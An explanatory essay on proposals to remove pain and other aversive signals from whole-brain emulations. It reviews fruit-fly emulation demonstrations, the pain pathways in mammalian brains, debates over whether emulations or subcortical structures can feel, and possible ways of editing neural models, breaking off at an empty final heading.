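# Removing pain and other aversive signals from whole-brain emulations

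## Whole-brain emulation and the proposal to leave out pain

Whole-brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for copying a particular human or animal brain into software. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes the plan as scanning one brain in detail and building a model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher and computational neuroscientist who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, also raised the possibility that if a copy behaves like the original because it works the same way, it may also feel pain. He suggested giving emulated laboratory animals virtual painkillers, or building them without the signals that carry pain.

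Nobody has yet built an emulation that could report pain, so researchers have to infer what removing pain from one would do from living brains, people and animals who lack pain, and theories of learning and mind.

### How an emulation would be made

"Emulation" has a narrower meaning than "simulation". In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, whatever goes on inside it, and an emulation only if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. Similarly, a program can print "ouch" without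 containing anything that corresponds to a pain signal, in which case only the printing could be removed. An emulation would contain counterparts of the original's nerve cells, including the ones that carry pain.

Researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can reach in a living animal, because the later steps cannot recover how strongly or how fast a neuron responds. Then they kill the animal, fix its brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses (junctions) between them.

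A connectome is only a wiring diagram, so a modeller has to add a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs. One of the simplest models, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, sums its inputs, loses part of the sum over time, and fires a pulse when the sum reaches a threshold. More detailed models track the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Synapses can have fixed strengths or strengths that change with use, but an emulation needs strengths that change in order to learn. Finally, the modeller connects the brain to a simulated body and environment so that it can sense and move.

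For someone who wants to remove pain, the attraction of such a model is that its wiring is a table of numbers. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains the arrangement for a simple model of the fruit fly's brain. An entry *A*ᵢⱼ in the table gives the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if *j* inhibits *i*. The strength of the connection is then

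*w*ᵢⱼ = *g* × *A*ᵢⱼ

where *g* is one constant for the whole brain. To cut a connection, the editor sets its entry to zero. A drug spreads to every cell that has the right receptor, and a surgeon's lesion destroys whatever tissue lies in its path, but this edit changes one number, and anyone who kept the old number can put it back. Sandberg remarked in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that one can also run an emulation in several instances, stop it, delete it and restore it from a backup. An editor could therefore try a change on one copy and compare it with an unedited twin in the same situation.

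An editor can set any connection to zero, but removing only pain requires knowing which connections carry it. Emulation may not provide that knowledge. Sandberg counted it as a feature of emulation that it copies intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". Restoring the original connection strengths does not undo what the brain learned while they were set to zero. Restoring a backup does, but it also erases everything the emulation has gone through since the backup was made. If emulations can suffer, so can the copies used to test edits, including edits that go wrong.

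### From the fly to the mouse

Researchers have taken the whole sequence, from connectome to moving body, furthest in the fruit fly. On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg of the company Eon Systems announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). He claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from the graph of connections, their weights (taken from synapse counts), a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire rule.

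Eon Systems' longer technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), came out two days later and is much more modest. It describes combining parts that other groups had mostly published already. The brain is a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. The body is NeuroMechFly, a jointed virtual fly in a physics engine. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory events to the matching sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads the activity of a few descending neurons (cells that carry commands from brain to body), and turns that activity into movement. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues to food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats.

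Controllers that programmers trained to imitate real flies produce the walking, while the connectome-based brain model supplies little more than speed and direction. The team also chose by hand how strongly particular neurons affect particular movements. The visual signals have so little effect on behaviour that Eon Systems calls them "somewhat 'decorative'". Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The company also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does. Its account does not include the 91% figure, which cannot be a share of what real flies do because the virtual fly has only a handful of behaviours.

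The simulated fly is of very little use for studying pain. Its inputs include bitter tastes, which repel flies, and looming shapes activate escape neurons in the brain model, though the virtual body does not yet flee. The company describes no detectors of bodily damage. Because the simulation largely lacks learning, a bitter taste could make the fly turn away but could do little to teach it to avoid the source later.

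Outside criticism has come mainly in response to a later wave of demonstrations. In September 2026 researchers released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and within days hobbyists had connected it to video games. Mineault, a neuroscientist, replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. His technical objections also apply to the Shiu model, on which Eon built. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties and found the one global constant by trial and error. Even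 this crude model reproduces feeding and grooming circuits, which is a real finding about flies, whose wiring varies little from one animal to the next, but the model is far from a copy of a particular fly.

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That timeline looks very optimistic. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Eon's Philip Shiu, estimate that mapping a neuron cost roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace. The data could fill exabytes (billions of gigabytes). No one has recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons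 in any animal's brain at once. Models also mostly leave out neuromodulators, the chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond. This omission is directly relevant to pain, because morphine works by mimicking one family of neuromodulators.

### Sandberg's proposal

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a "principle of analogy" for the treatment of virtual animals. As quoted by BioEdge, the principle is to assume that an emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* gives a second version, in which one should treat the emulation as the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence".

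Sandberg gives the example of a researcher who pinches a rat's tail, making the rat squeal and run, which is a serious matter under the rules on animal research. If the researcher instead uses virtual-reality gloves to pinch the tail of an emulated rat, the principle of analogy implies that this is just as cruel, unless there is reason to think that the emulated rat has no experiences. When Ars Technica asked what such a reason would look like, Sandberg suggested internal electrical activity unlike the real animal's, which would show that the copy was poor. The counterpart of an epileptic seizure might also point to a lack of consciousness, though he found that case closer to something worrying. Both examples are failures of the emulation, so the exception would apply less as emulations became more accurate, and a very accurate emulated rat would get the same protection as a real one.

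Sandberg proposed virtual painkillers for virtual mice in a talk that Gizmodo reported. He told Ars Technica that they could be far better than real ones: "You literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain." To Live Science he described this as a "better safe than sorry" policy. He argued that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, so the decent thing is to assume that it might and avoid hurting it.

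This argument from caution is hard to fault as long as the precaution does little harm. Giving a painkiller for the length of an experiment probably does little harm, and laboratories already give them to real rats. Building a rat that never has pain signals is a different intervention, because that rat has to grow up, explore and look after its body without them. Neither Live Science nor Ars Technica discusses what else the missing signals did for the animal. The Ars Technica reporter did raise a different objection, that the proposal treats pain as an animal's only source of suffering.

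### Five terms and a hot stove

"The signals that would correspond to pain" could refer to several distinct things, even in a case as ordinary as touching a hot stove.

Heat activates nociceptors, the sensory neurons that respond to damaging stimuli. They send electrical signals to the spinal cord, which passes them on to the brain, as National Geographic's *Scientists are unraveling the mysteries of pain* describes. This detection and transmission is called nociception, and it requires no conscious experience. A patient under general anaesthetic whose hand touched a hot stove would feel nothing, although the nociceptors in the hand would still respond.

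Pain is something a waking person feels, such as a fairly strong burning in the palm. Besides its location, quality and strength, pain normally has an unpleasantness, which makes it bad to undergo. In Scientific American's *Targeting Certain Brain Cells Can Switch Off Pain*, the Stanford researcher Grégory Scherrer calls pain "both a sensory and emotional experience", and his group identified neurons that seem to encode the unpleasantness. The best reason to name the unpleasantness separately is that some people with brain damage would report the burning in the palm but not mind it.

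An aversive signal is any neural signal that drives avoidance or teaches it. Examples include the signals that make a person jerk their hand off a hot stove and the brief fear that stops them when they reach towards it a week later. The fear occurs without pain or injury.

Suffering is a felt state that is bad for the one who is in it. Pain can involve little suffering, as when a cook burns a palm, swears and carries on. Suffering can also continue after a painkiller has dulled the pain, as when a pianist lies awake afraid that a burned hand will not heal. In a contribution to Edge's *WHAT DO YOU THINK ABOUT MACHINES THAT THINK?* (2015), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger sets a stricter condition, that only a being with a conscious model of itself can suffer, because suffering includes the sense that the bad state is one's own. On his view, a simple animal might have pain without suffering.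 The broader definition, which requires no self-model, better suits a policy of caution because nobody knows which animals have one.

Silencing an emulated rat's nociceptors removes one source of suffering, but the smell of a cat can still frighten the rat, and a bare virtual cage can still make it miserable. Removing every aversive signal would be a far larger edit, and would also remove the fear that keeps the rat away from the cat. If unpleasantness has its own circuitry, an edit aimed only at that circuitry would leave the rat able to feel where it is hurt.

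### Whether an emulation could feel

The welfare case for any of these edits assumes that a faithful emulation could feel. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind have a reason to accept this, because they hold that a mental state depends on its causes and effects and that the material makes no difference. Many of them require the right internal organisation as well as the right outward behaviour, and an emulation is meant to have that organisation, unlike the diary-trained language model.

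David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument supports the same conclusion. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons a few at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, until the whole brain is silicon. If the silicon brain's experiences were very different from the original's, experience would have to change sharply between two neighbouring stages that differ in only a small part of the brain. Surgeons could then install a switch between the two versions of that part. Each flip would change the person's experience sharply, but the person would notice nothing, because every function, including noticing and reporting, would stay the same. Chalmers finds this too implausible to believe and concludes that systems that function in the same way have the same experiences.

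The argument depends on that last judgement. Someone who thinks that feeling depends on living tissue can accept the odd result, since the chips would produce the same reports whatever happened to the feeling. Chalmers's argument is also about exact functional copies. An emulation without pain signals is not an exact copy, so even if the argument is right, it gives less guidance about what that emulation feels.

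David Pearce, who wants to abolish all involuntary suffering, rejects the assumption. He told Ludwig Raal that no classical digital computer can solve the binding problem, which is how separate processes combine into one unified experience. If he is right, a digital emulation has no pain to remove.

Sandberg hopes that experience with emulations will help. He told Live Science that once there is a human emulation, people can ask it whether it is conscious or in pain, and the answers will start to be philosophically relevant. They may be less informative than he hopes, because a faithful copy of a person who would say "yes, that hurts" will say the same on both Pearce's view and Chalmers's.

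A small sum shows what depends on the assumption. Let *p* be the probability that the emulation can feel, *B* the suffering that the edit would spare it if it can, and *H* the harm that the edit would then do it by taking away whatever the pain was good for. Let *C* be the cost to everyone else, such as the engineering work and the experiments that no longer describe a normal animal. The edit is worth making if

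*p* × (*B* − *H*) > *C*

If emulations cannot feel, *p* is zero, and removing pain makes the emulated mouse a worse model without benefiting any mouse. Sandberg's caution amounts to the claim that *p* is too large to ignore when *B* may be great, but this does not establish the size of *H*. If losing pain harms an emulation more than the pain did, removing it is a mistake at every value of *p*, and the makers have more reason to leave it in as they become more certain that the emulation can feel.

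## Where aversive signals run in the brain

An editor must find the connections that carry pain before cutting them. In the fruit fly, researchers have found the cells that drive a simpler process, learning from punishment. A fly that smells an odour while getting an electric shock later avoids that odour. In 2009 researchers used light to switch on groups of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that changes how other neurons respond and learn. They traced the signal that teaches flies this avoidance to a cluster of 12 cells called PPL1. These cells send fibres to a few zones of the mushroom body, where the fly stores memories of smells. Switching them on while a fly smells an odour makes it avoid that odour later, even if it never received a shock.

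An editor with a fly connectome could look up the 12 cells and set their outgoing connections to zero. The emulated fly would probably still recoil from a shock but struggle to learn which smell had come with it. This prediction is uncertain because the experiment showed that the cells are sufficient to form an aversive memory, but other cells might be able to form one without them. No one knows whether a fly feels anything when the 12 cells fire, so the edit might impair learning without removing any suffering.

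In a mammal the list of cells is far longer, and a damage signal takes several routes at once.

### From the skin to the brainstem

When a hand touches a hot stove, heat opens channels in the endings of nociceptors, which fire and excite neurons in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter. Silencing the nociceptors would stop burns from hurting without removing ordinary touch, which travels mostly in other fibres. But pain can also start further along the pathway. According to Devor's *Where is pain in the brain?* (2016), electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, brainstem or thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) reliably produces pain, and strokes in pain-related areas of the cortex frequently leave people with chronic pain.

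Some neurons in the spinal cord drive the muscles that pull a hand away from a hot stove, while others send the signal up to the brain. *Neural ensembles that encode nocifensive mechanical and heat pain* (Zhang, Kupari and colleagues, 2025) identified groups of neurons in the mouse spinal cord that encode painful pressure and heat. If an editor cut only the fibres that run up to the brain, the emulation's hand would still jerk back, but the emulation would not feel the burn. Surgeons sometimes make a similar cut in people with cancer. It removes pain and the sense of temperature on the opposite side of the body below the cut and spares most touch, though the pain can return.

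The fibres that carry pain signals up to the brain divide into two sets of pathways, which Price (2000) described in *Psychological and neural mechanisms of the affective dimension of pain*. One set runs directly to the medial thalamus and to limbic structures, the parts of the brain most involved in emotion. The other goes first to the somatosensory cortex, which maps the surface of the body, and reaches the limbic structures after the brain has combined the signal with memory and context. Both end in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner face of each hemisphere, and in structures below the cortex. Cutting either set alone leaves the other intact, so an emulation without the direct pathways can still feel the distress that comes from recognising an injury and what it may mean.

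The direct route passes through the parabrachial nucleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem. *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* describes how this nucleus relays damage signals from the spinal cord to the central nucleus of the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. Some parabrachial neurons make a signalling molecule called CGRP. *Calcitonin Gene‐Related Peptide (CGRP)‐Expressing Neurons in the External Lateral Parabrachial Area* (2025) reviews earlier work in which mice without these neurons reacted less to painful heat and did not learn to avoid the place where they met it. In the paper's new experiments, mice lost almost no sleep to a painful stimulus if the researchers had deleted the neurons or silenced them with light. Removing these neurons comes close to producing the animal Sandberg had in mind, one that pain hardly disturbs, but the animal also loses some of its ability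 to learn from injury.

*Parabrachial bombesin receptor subtype 3 neurons facilitate heat hypersensitivity in persistent pain* (2026) describes another group of parabrachial cells, which hardly respond to heat in a healthy mouse. After inflammation or a nerve injury, they respond strongly and help make the animal oversensitive to heat. Silencing them should leave an ordinary burn painful but reduce the extra soreness that follows. That seems beneficial, although soreness around a wound also discourages an animal from using a limb before it has healed.

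### In the cortex and the amygdala

In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain* (2019), Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues summarise evidence that people with damage to the somatosensory cortex are worse at locating a pain and describing its strength, but dislike and avoid it as much as before. The unpleasantness, which this damage leaves intact, matters more for an emulation's welfare than the ability to locate or describe pain. Bushnell, Duncan and colleagues noted in *Pain perception* (1999) that brain scans do not consistently show activity in the primary somatosensory cortex during pain. Surgeons used to treat chronic pain by removing the strip of cortex that maps the painful limb, but Devor reports that patients got temporary relief at best.

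The insula, a fold of cortex beneath the temporal and frontal lobes, is a riskier target. *Dexmedetomidine Rapidly Relieves Stress‐Induced Hyperalgesia via Presynaptic α2‐Adrenergic Inhibition* (2026) reports that mice withdrew their paws from lighter pressure and sooner from heat when experimenters activated excitatory neurons in the front of the insula. In people, losing the insula sometimes reduces sensitivity to pain, but Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, reviewed other cases in which damage on one side made patients oversensitive to it. Damage to the rear of the insula and the cortex next to it can also cause severe, lasting pain in someone who had none before.

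The amygdala is more directly linked to unpleasantness. Surgeons treating a man known as H.M. for epilepsy removed his amygdala and neighbouring tissue on both sides of the brain. In a later test, he did not find even the hottest stimulus painful. *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* attributes this to the missing amygdala. Feinstein and colleagues are more cautious, because H.M. may also have had nerve damage in his limbs.

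Signals also run down from the brain to the spinal cord, where they suppress pain. The central amygdala sends fibres to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that can act through the lower brainstem to weaken damage signals as they enter the spinal cord. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a 2025 review, describes how this connection lets an animal in mortal danger act without pain getting in the way. A placebo can also activate the descending system, at least in rats, according to *Opioidergic activation of the descending pain inhibitory system underlies placebo analgesia* (2025).

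If an editor mistook these connections for part of the pain pathway and deleted them, the emulation would lose a means of suppressing pain. *A molecularly defined basalo-prefrontal-thalamic circuit regulates sensory and affective dimensions of pain* (2026) reports that, in male mice, activating a particular group of prefrontal neurons relieved both the sensory and the unpleasant side of inflammatory pain. Persistently silencing the same neurons made the mice more sensitive to pain. Briefly silencing them had no measurable effect, so a short test of that deletion would have missed the harm.

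### Separating the unpleasantness from the sensation

In the classic human experiment, Rainville, Duncan and colleagues (1997), in *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex*, used hypnosis to try to change how unpleasant a painful stimulus was without changing how strong it felt. According to *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain*, they recruited eight people who were easy to hypnotise. The experimenters applied painful heat while suggesting that it was becoming more or less unpleasant. After each scan, the volunteers rated the heat's strength and unpleasantness. Their ratings of unpleasantness changed with the suggestions, but their ratings of strength did not. The scans, which tracked blood flow, showed that activity also changed in the anterior cingulate but not in the primary somatosensory cortex.

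*Toward a Predictive Coding Account of Hypnotic Hypoalgesia* (2026) reports that suggestions about the strength of pain, rather than its unpleasantness, change activity in the primary somatosensory cortex. Strength and unpleasantness can therefore change separately in the healthy brain, and a person can describe the difference. But a brain scan can't show whether cingulate activity produces the unpleasantness or follows it, and anyone editing an emulation to remove pain needs to know which.

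Rats cannot rate how unpleasant a pain is, so experimenters relieve a rat's pain in one chamber and see whether it later prefers that chamber. *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers destroyed cingulate neurons that carry mu-opioid receptors, the receptors morphine acts on. Pain relief still reversed the rats' oversensitivity to touch and heat, but they no longer preferred the chamber where they had received it. They still learned to prefer a chamber where they had received cocaine, so the damage had not abolished their ability to learn about rewards.

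The pain may have stopped bothering these rats, so that relief was worth nothing to them. It may also have bothered them as before while relief stopped feeling good, which would be much worse. A second result in the same review favours the worse explanation. Injecting naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, into the same area also abolished the preference, and there is no obvious reason why blocking the brain's own painkillers would make pain less unpleasant. Activating the receptors instead led injured rats to prefer the place where it happened, though their reactions to touch and heat stayed the same. Someone editing the cingulate would do better to strengthen this opioid signal than to delete the cells that receive it.

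Reflex tests would miss all of this, because an animal can react normally to heat however much or little unpleasantness it feels. In *An Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neuronal Ensemble Controls Contextual Opioid Analgesic Tolerance*, Perez, Mineur and colleagues (2025) silenced the anterior cingulate of mice that had received no opioids, and the animals reacted to heat as usual.

Corder and colleagues looked for neural activity underlying the unpleasantness of pain in the basolateral amygdala, which is next to the central nucleus. They fixed miniature microscopes to the heads of nine mice and recorded 3,397 active neurons while pricking the animals' hind paws or applying painful heat and cold. About 24% of the neurons responded. When these neurons were more active, the mice tried more vigorously to escape.

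Next, the team used pin pricks to tag the responding neurons with an artificial receptor, so that a drug could silence them. Mice given the drug still detected a painful stimulus and pulled the paw away, but they spent less time attending to the paw and made less effort to escape. On a track with a painfully cold end (below 17°C) and a painfully hot one (above 42°C), control mice quickly learned to keep to the middle. The mice with silenced neurons went back to the ends more often and stayed longer. They were no less anxious than controls on a raised maze, and they liked sugar water at least as much.

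This experiment comes closer than any other to showing that an editor could remove the unpleasantness of pain and keep the sensation. The mice could not report what they felt, so tending a paw and escaping have to serve as evidence that the pain bothered them. The behaviour that disappeared also protects mice from burning their feet.

Which neurons to silence also depends on the animal's history. After the researchers injured a nerve, light touch activated almost four times as much of the pain-responsive group as before. Silencing the neurons that touch now activated made the injured mice much less distressed by touch, but their reflexes stayed oversensitive. Chronic pain also strengthens the somatosensory cortex's input to the cingulate, according to *Recent progress in chronic pain-related negative emotions and cognitive dysfunction* (2026). An editor of a scan from someone with long-standing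 pain therefore could not rely on a map from healthy brains.

### A man without the usual structures

If the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala generate the unpleasantness of pain, a person who has lost all three should not find pain unpleasant. Feinstein and colleagues tested such a person, whom they call Roger. When he was 28, a viral brain infection destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate and all of his amygdala, on both sides. He has severe amnesia, but his intelligence and language are normal.

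The researchers tested Roger when he was 55. On four separate days he put a hand into circulating water at 0°C, behind a curtain, after a control run with warm water. He did not know in advance which he would get. He rated the warm water near zero. In three of the cold trials his rating rose to the maximum of 10, and in the fourth it reached 8.7 before he pulled his hand out. He kept his hand in the cold water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. He shouted throughout, and at one point said "I want it out!"

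Roger's ratings of unpleasantness, facial expressions, heart rate and decision to withdraw together provide very strong evidence that he felt pain. The evidence that his pain was excessive is weaker, because the comparison group was much younger, averaging 29. He also understood the question. When asked to distinguish pain from how much it bothered him, he said that the bother "might be enough to teach you not to do it again".

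Silencing a fraction of one structure may have had such an effect on mice because they had only the length of an experiment to adapt, whereas Roger had 27 years. Feinstein and colleagues suspect that his brain reorganised and that other regions took over. They also suggest that the missing structures normally help to suppress pain, which would explain the shouting. Differences between mice and people, or between escaping pain and minding it, may also matter.

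If the first explanation is right, the changes in connection strength that let an emulation learn might also rebuild the unpleasantness after an edit removes it. Freezing the connections would prevent this, but it would also stop the emulation from learning.

### Aversive signals other than pain

Silencing pain neurons can affect much more than pain, because many of them also respond to other unpleasant events. Corder and colleagues also exposed their mice to bitter quinine, a foul smell, loud noise, puffs of air and electric shocks. Only about 6% of the neurons they imaged responded to natural painful stimuli and to none of the other stimuli. These were roughly a quarter of the neurons that responded to pain. An editor who deletes only this quarter, to keep the cells that also respond to other events, may leave much of the pain.

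The CGRP neurons of the brainstem also have more than one function. In *Parabrachial Calca Neurons Influence Aversive and Appetitive Taste Function*, Lemon, Li and colleagues (2025) dampened these neurons in mice and measured how the animals licked bitter, sweet and other solutions. They found that the neurons influence responses to tastes that mice like as well as tastes that they avoid. Recording what makes a neuron fire also does not reveal its function. In *Two parallel lateral hypothalamic GABAergic projections differentially modulate pain and anxiety*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026) followed two bundles of inhibitory fibres from the hypothalamus, one to the parabrachial nucleus and one to the thalamus. Painful, otherwise aversive and rewarding events all activated both bundles, and only manipulating the bundles revealed that they affect pain and anxiety differently.

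Other aversive states have their own circuitry. Nausea can begin in the area postrema, a brainstem area that detects toxins in the blood. Disappointment involves the lateral habenula, a small structure above the thalamus. When an expected reward fails to arrive, neurons there fire faster and many dopamine neurons in the midbrain briefly stop firing. Blocking every damage signal from the body would leave this circuit intact. In the fly, activity in the 12 PPL1 dopamine neurons marks something as bad, whereas in this mammalian circuit a pause in dopamine firing does. An editor therefore cannot assume that dopamine signals reward in every brain.

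The brain can produce fear without the amygdala. A rare genetic condition, Urbach-Wiethe disease, had destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain in a patient known as S.M., and horror films, large spiders and snakes barely frightened her. Justin Feinstein and his colleagues asked S.M., two other patients with the same condition and 12 healthy volunteers to inhale air with 35% carbon dioxide. They expected the patients to stay calm, because the amygdala detects carbon dioxide and can trigger panic. Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"* reports that all three patients feared suffocating and panicked more than the volunteers did. It was the first time S.M. had felt fear since childhood.

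The brain's main carbon dioxide sensor for breathing is in the brainstem, and *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* (2023) estimates that it is about ten times as sensitive as neurons in the amygdala. A suffocation alarm can therefore start outside the amygdala, although nobody has traced the whole route in S.M. If S.M. had been an emulation whose makers deleted the amygdala to remove her fear, years of tests with snakes and films would have led them to think the edit had worked, even though she could still feel a suffocation alarm.

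### Whether pain is felt below the cortex

Cutting a connection within the cortex can stop pain only if feeling pain depends on the cortex. Most researchers assume that it does, but Marshall Devor, a pain researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks they are probably wrong.

His case rests on a contrast between pain and the other senses. Stimulating the visual cortex of an awake person makes them see light, and destroying the primary visual cortex makes them blind. But when the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Theodore Rasmussen stimulated the cortex of awake patients, only about 1% of the sites produced pain, though many lay in areas that are active during pain. In the rear of the insula, the figure is about 10%. Epileptic seizures, which activate large areas of cortex, rarely begin with pain, and damage to the cortex hardly ever abolishes it. From similar evidence,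 Baron and Devor (2022) concluded in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* that pain is felt below the cortex, perhaps in the brainstem.

One objection to Devor's argument is that pain might need several cortical regions at once. If any two of three regions were enough, stimulating one would cause no pain and destroying one would leave pain intact, as Devor observes. He answers that seizures often spread across several regions and still seldom hurt. Roger's case also counts against the objection, since he lost most of the obvious candidate regions. But he kept his primary somatosensory cortex on both sides and his secondary somatosensory cortex on the left, so his case does not rule out that pain arises in the cortex.

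Causing pain by stimulating a region below the cortex does not settle whether the pain arises there. Devor doubts that the pain caused by stimulating the insula arises in the insula, because the current may have spread to deeper structures. His opponents can likewise argue that stimulating the brainstem hurts because the signal travels up to the cortex.

*Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (Baron, Minert and Devor, 2025), a short commentary on an article about how complex brains evolved, proposes that consciousness began with pain and that the cortex came much later, to supply it with richer information. Its argument is that vision needs a lot of computation before it is useful, while the message of pain, fight or flee, is available at the first synapse in the central nervous system. This explains why an animal can flee without a cortex, but not why fleeing should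 feel like anything. The spinal reflex that pulls a hand off a stove uses the same message and, as far as anyone can tell, involves no feeling.

Researchers also disagree about whether consciousness in general depends on the cortex. Merker (2007) argued that the upper brainstem contains a system organised for conscious function. Three years earlier he had spent a week with five families whose children included some born without a cerebral cortex. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* recounts how the children giggled, played and responded to what went on around them. Matthias Michel, a philosopher at MIT, is not persuaded, because the children's reactions might be unconscious, like those of people with damage to the visual cortex who can respond to objects they insist they cannot see. The neuroscientist Anil Seth leans towards the view that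 consciousness depends on the cortex but thinks the evidence cannot settle the matter.

On Michel's view, an editor could block damage signals from reaching the cortex, and the emulation would still flinch but feel no pain. If Devor is right, the same edit could leave the raw pain in place and remove the emulation's ability to locate it, think about it or tell anyone. It might also make the pain worse, since the cortex normally helps suppress it. A cautious editor would therefore have to work below the cortex as well, on cells that also handle taste, sleep and learning.

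Michel says he would be "blown away", and would doubt his view, if someone who had lost the sensation of pain through damage to the cortex regained it during stimulation of a deeper structure. Focused ultrasound can now reach those structures without surgery, but suitable patients are hard to find because damage to the cortex rarely takes pain away.

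## Ways of editing the signals, and how to tell whether suffering has gone

An editor who has chosen which cells to work on still has to decide what to do to them. The leaky integrate-and-fire model makes the options easy to compare. If *v*ᵢ is the voltage of neuron *i*, measured from its resting level, then

τ d*v*ᵢ/d*t* = −*v*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ + *I*ᵢ

where τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away, *s*ⱼ is the recent firing of neuron *j*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from *j* to *i*, and *I*ᵢ is the input from outside the brain. The neuron fires when *v*ᵢ reaches a threshold. An editor can change the inputs, the connection strengths or the way the cells respond, or can leave the network alone and stop the program when something goes wrong.

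### The edits

Input removal sets *I*ᵢ to zero for the neurons that receive damage signals. In a set-up like Eon's, the program stops passing those signals to the brain model. This takes less knowledge of the brain than any other edit, since whoever builds the virtual body has to label its sensors anyway. It is harder if the emulation leaves out the spinal cord, because some of the fibres that run up from the cord respond to both touch and injury. Input removal cannot remove pain that starts inside the brain, as happens after some strokes. Passing the signals again reverses the edit.

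Deletion sets every connection leaving the chosen cells to zero. The editor has to know everything those cells do, because deletion removes all of it. Deleting the CGRP neurons, for example, also removes their responses to taste. Many neurons fire steadily even when nothing is happening, and their targets depend on this background activity. If the deleted cells normally inhibit other cells, the other cells become overactive. A programmer, unlike a surgeon, can remedy this by replacing each cell's output with its long-run average, so that the targets lose the signal but keep the steady input. The editor can later restore the original connection strengths, though the rest of the network may have changed by then.

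Gain reduction multiplies the strength of the chosen connections by a factor *k* between 0 and 1. Because a neuron fires only when its input reaches a threshold, this can block weak signals entirely, as deletion would, while strong ones still get through. Suppose a neuron fires when its inputs raise its voltage by at least 15 millivolts, and that a pinprick raises it by 20 and a serious burn by 60. With *k* = 0.7, these become 14 and 42, so the neuron still fires in response to the burn but not the pinprick. The opposite would be better for the emulation's welfare, because this edit removes a mild, useful pain and leaves much of the severe one.

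A curve that flattens as the signal grows would work better than a constant factor. Saad and Bradley (2022), in *Digital suffering*, suggest narrowing the range of bad feelings so that the worst injuries cause only mild pain, while keeping the feelings in the same order from better to worse. To draw such a curve, an editor has to know how strongly the cells fire at each level of injury and how unpleasant each level feels. Resetting *k* to 1, or removing the curve, restores the original formula.

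A simulated opioid would change how cells respond. Morphine makes the sending cell at a synapse release less transmitter and makes the receiving cell harder to fire. If *c* is the dose and *r*ᵢ is the density of mu-opioid receptors on neuron *i*, a simple model would replace *w*ᵢⱼ, the weight of the synapse from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with *w*ᵢⱼ(1 − *acr*ⱼ) and subtract *bcr*ᵢ from neuron *i*'s input. Researchers would have to measure the constants *a* and *b*. An ordinary dose of morphine also slows breathing and can cause euphoria, because the cells that control breathing and reward carry the same receptors. In an emulation, the editor can set *c* to zero everywhere except, say, the anterior cingulate. Setting it to zero there too ends the treatment, but if the emulation reproduces how real cells adapt to opioids, it may go through withdrawal.

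A monitor computes a score at each step from the activity of selected neurons and intervenes only if the score passes a limit. Pausing the emulation is harmless because it doesn't experience the gap, but the pain continues when the run resumes. The monitor therefore has to remove the cause, give a simulated opioid, or restore a backup, which erases whatever the emulation has learned since the backup was saved.

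A monitor may detect suffering only after it has begun. To find out whether the emulation's next state involves suffering, the program has to compute that state, and if emulations can suffer, computing it may be enough to cause the suffering. To prevent suffering rather than cut it short, the monitor would have to act on an earlier sign, such as a burst of damage signals from the virtual body. False alarms are another problem, since a monitor that checks ten times a second and wrongly detects suffering once in 10,000 checks would interrupt the emulation about 86 times a day.

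### What a scan leaves out

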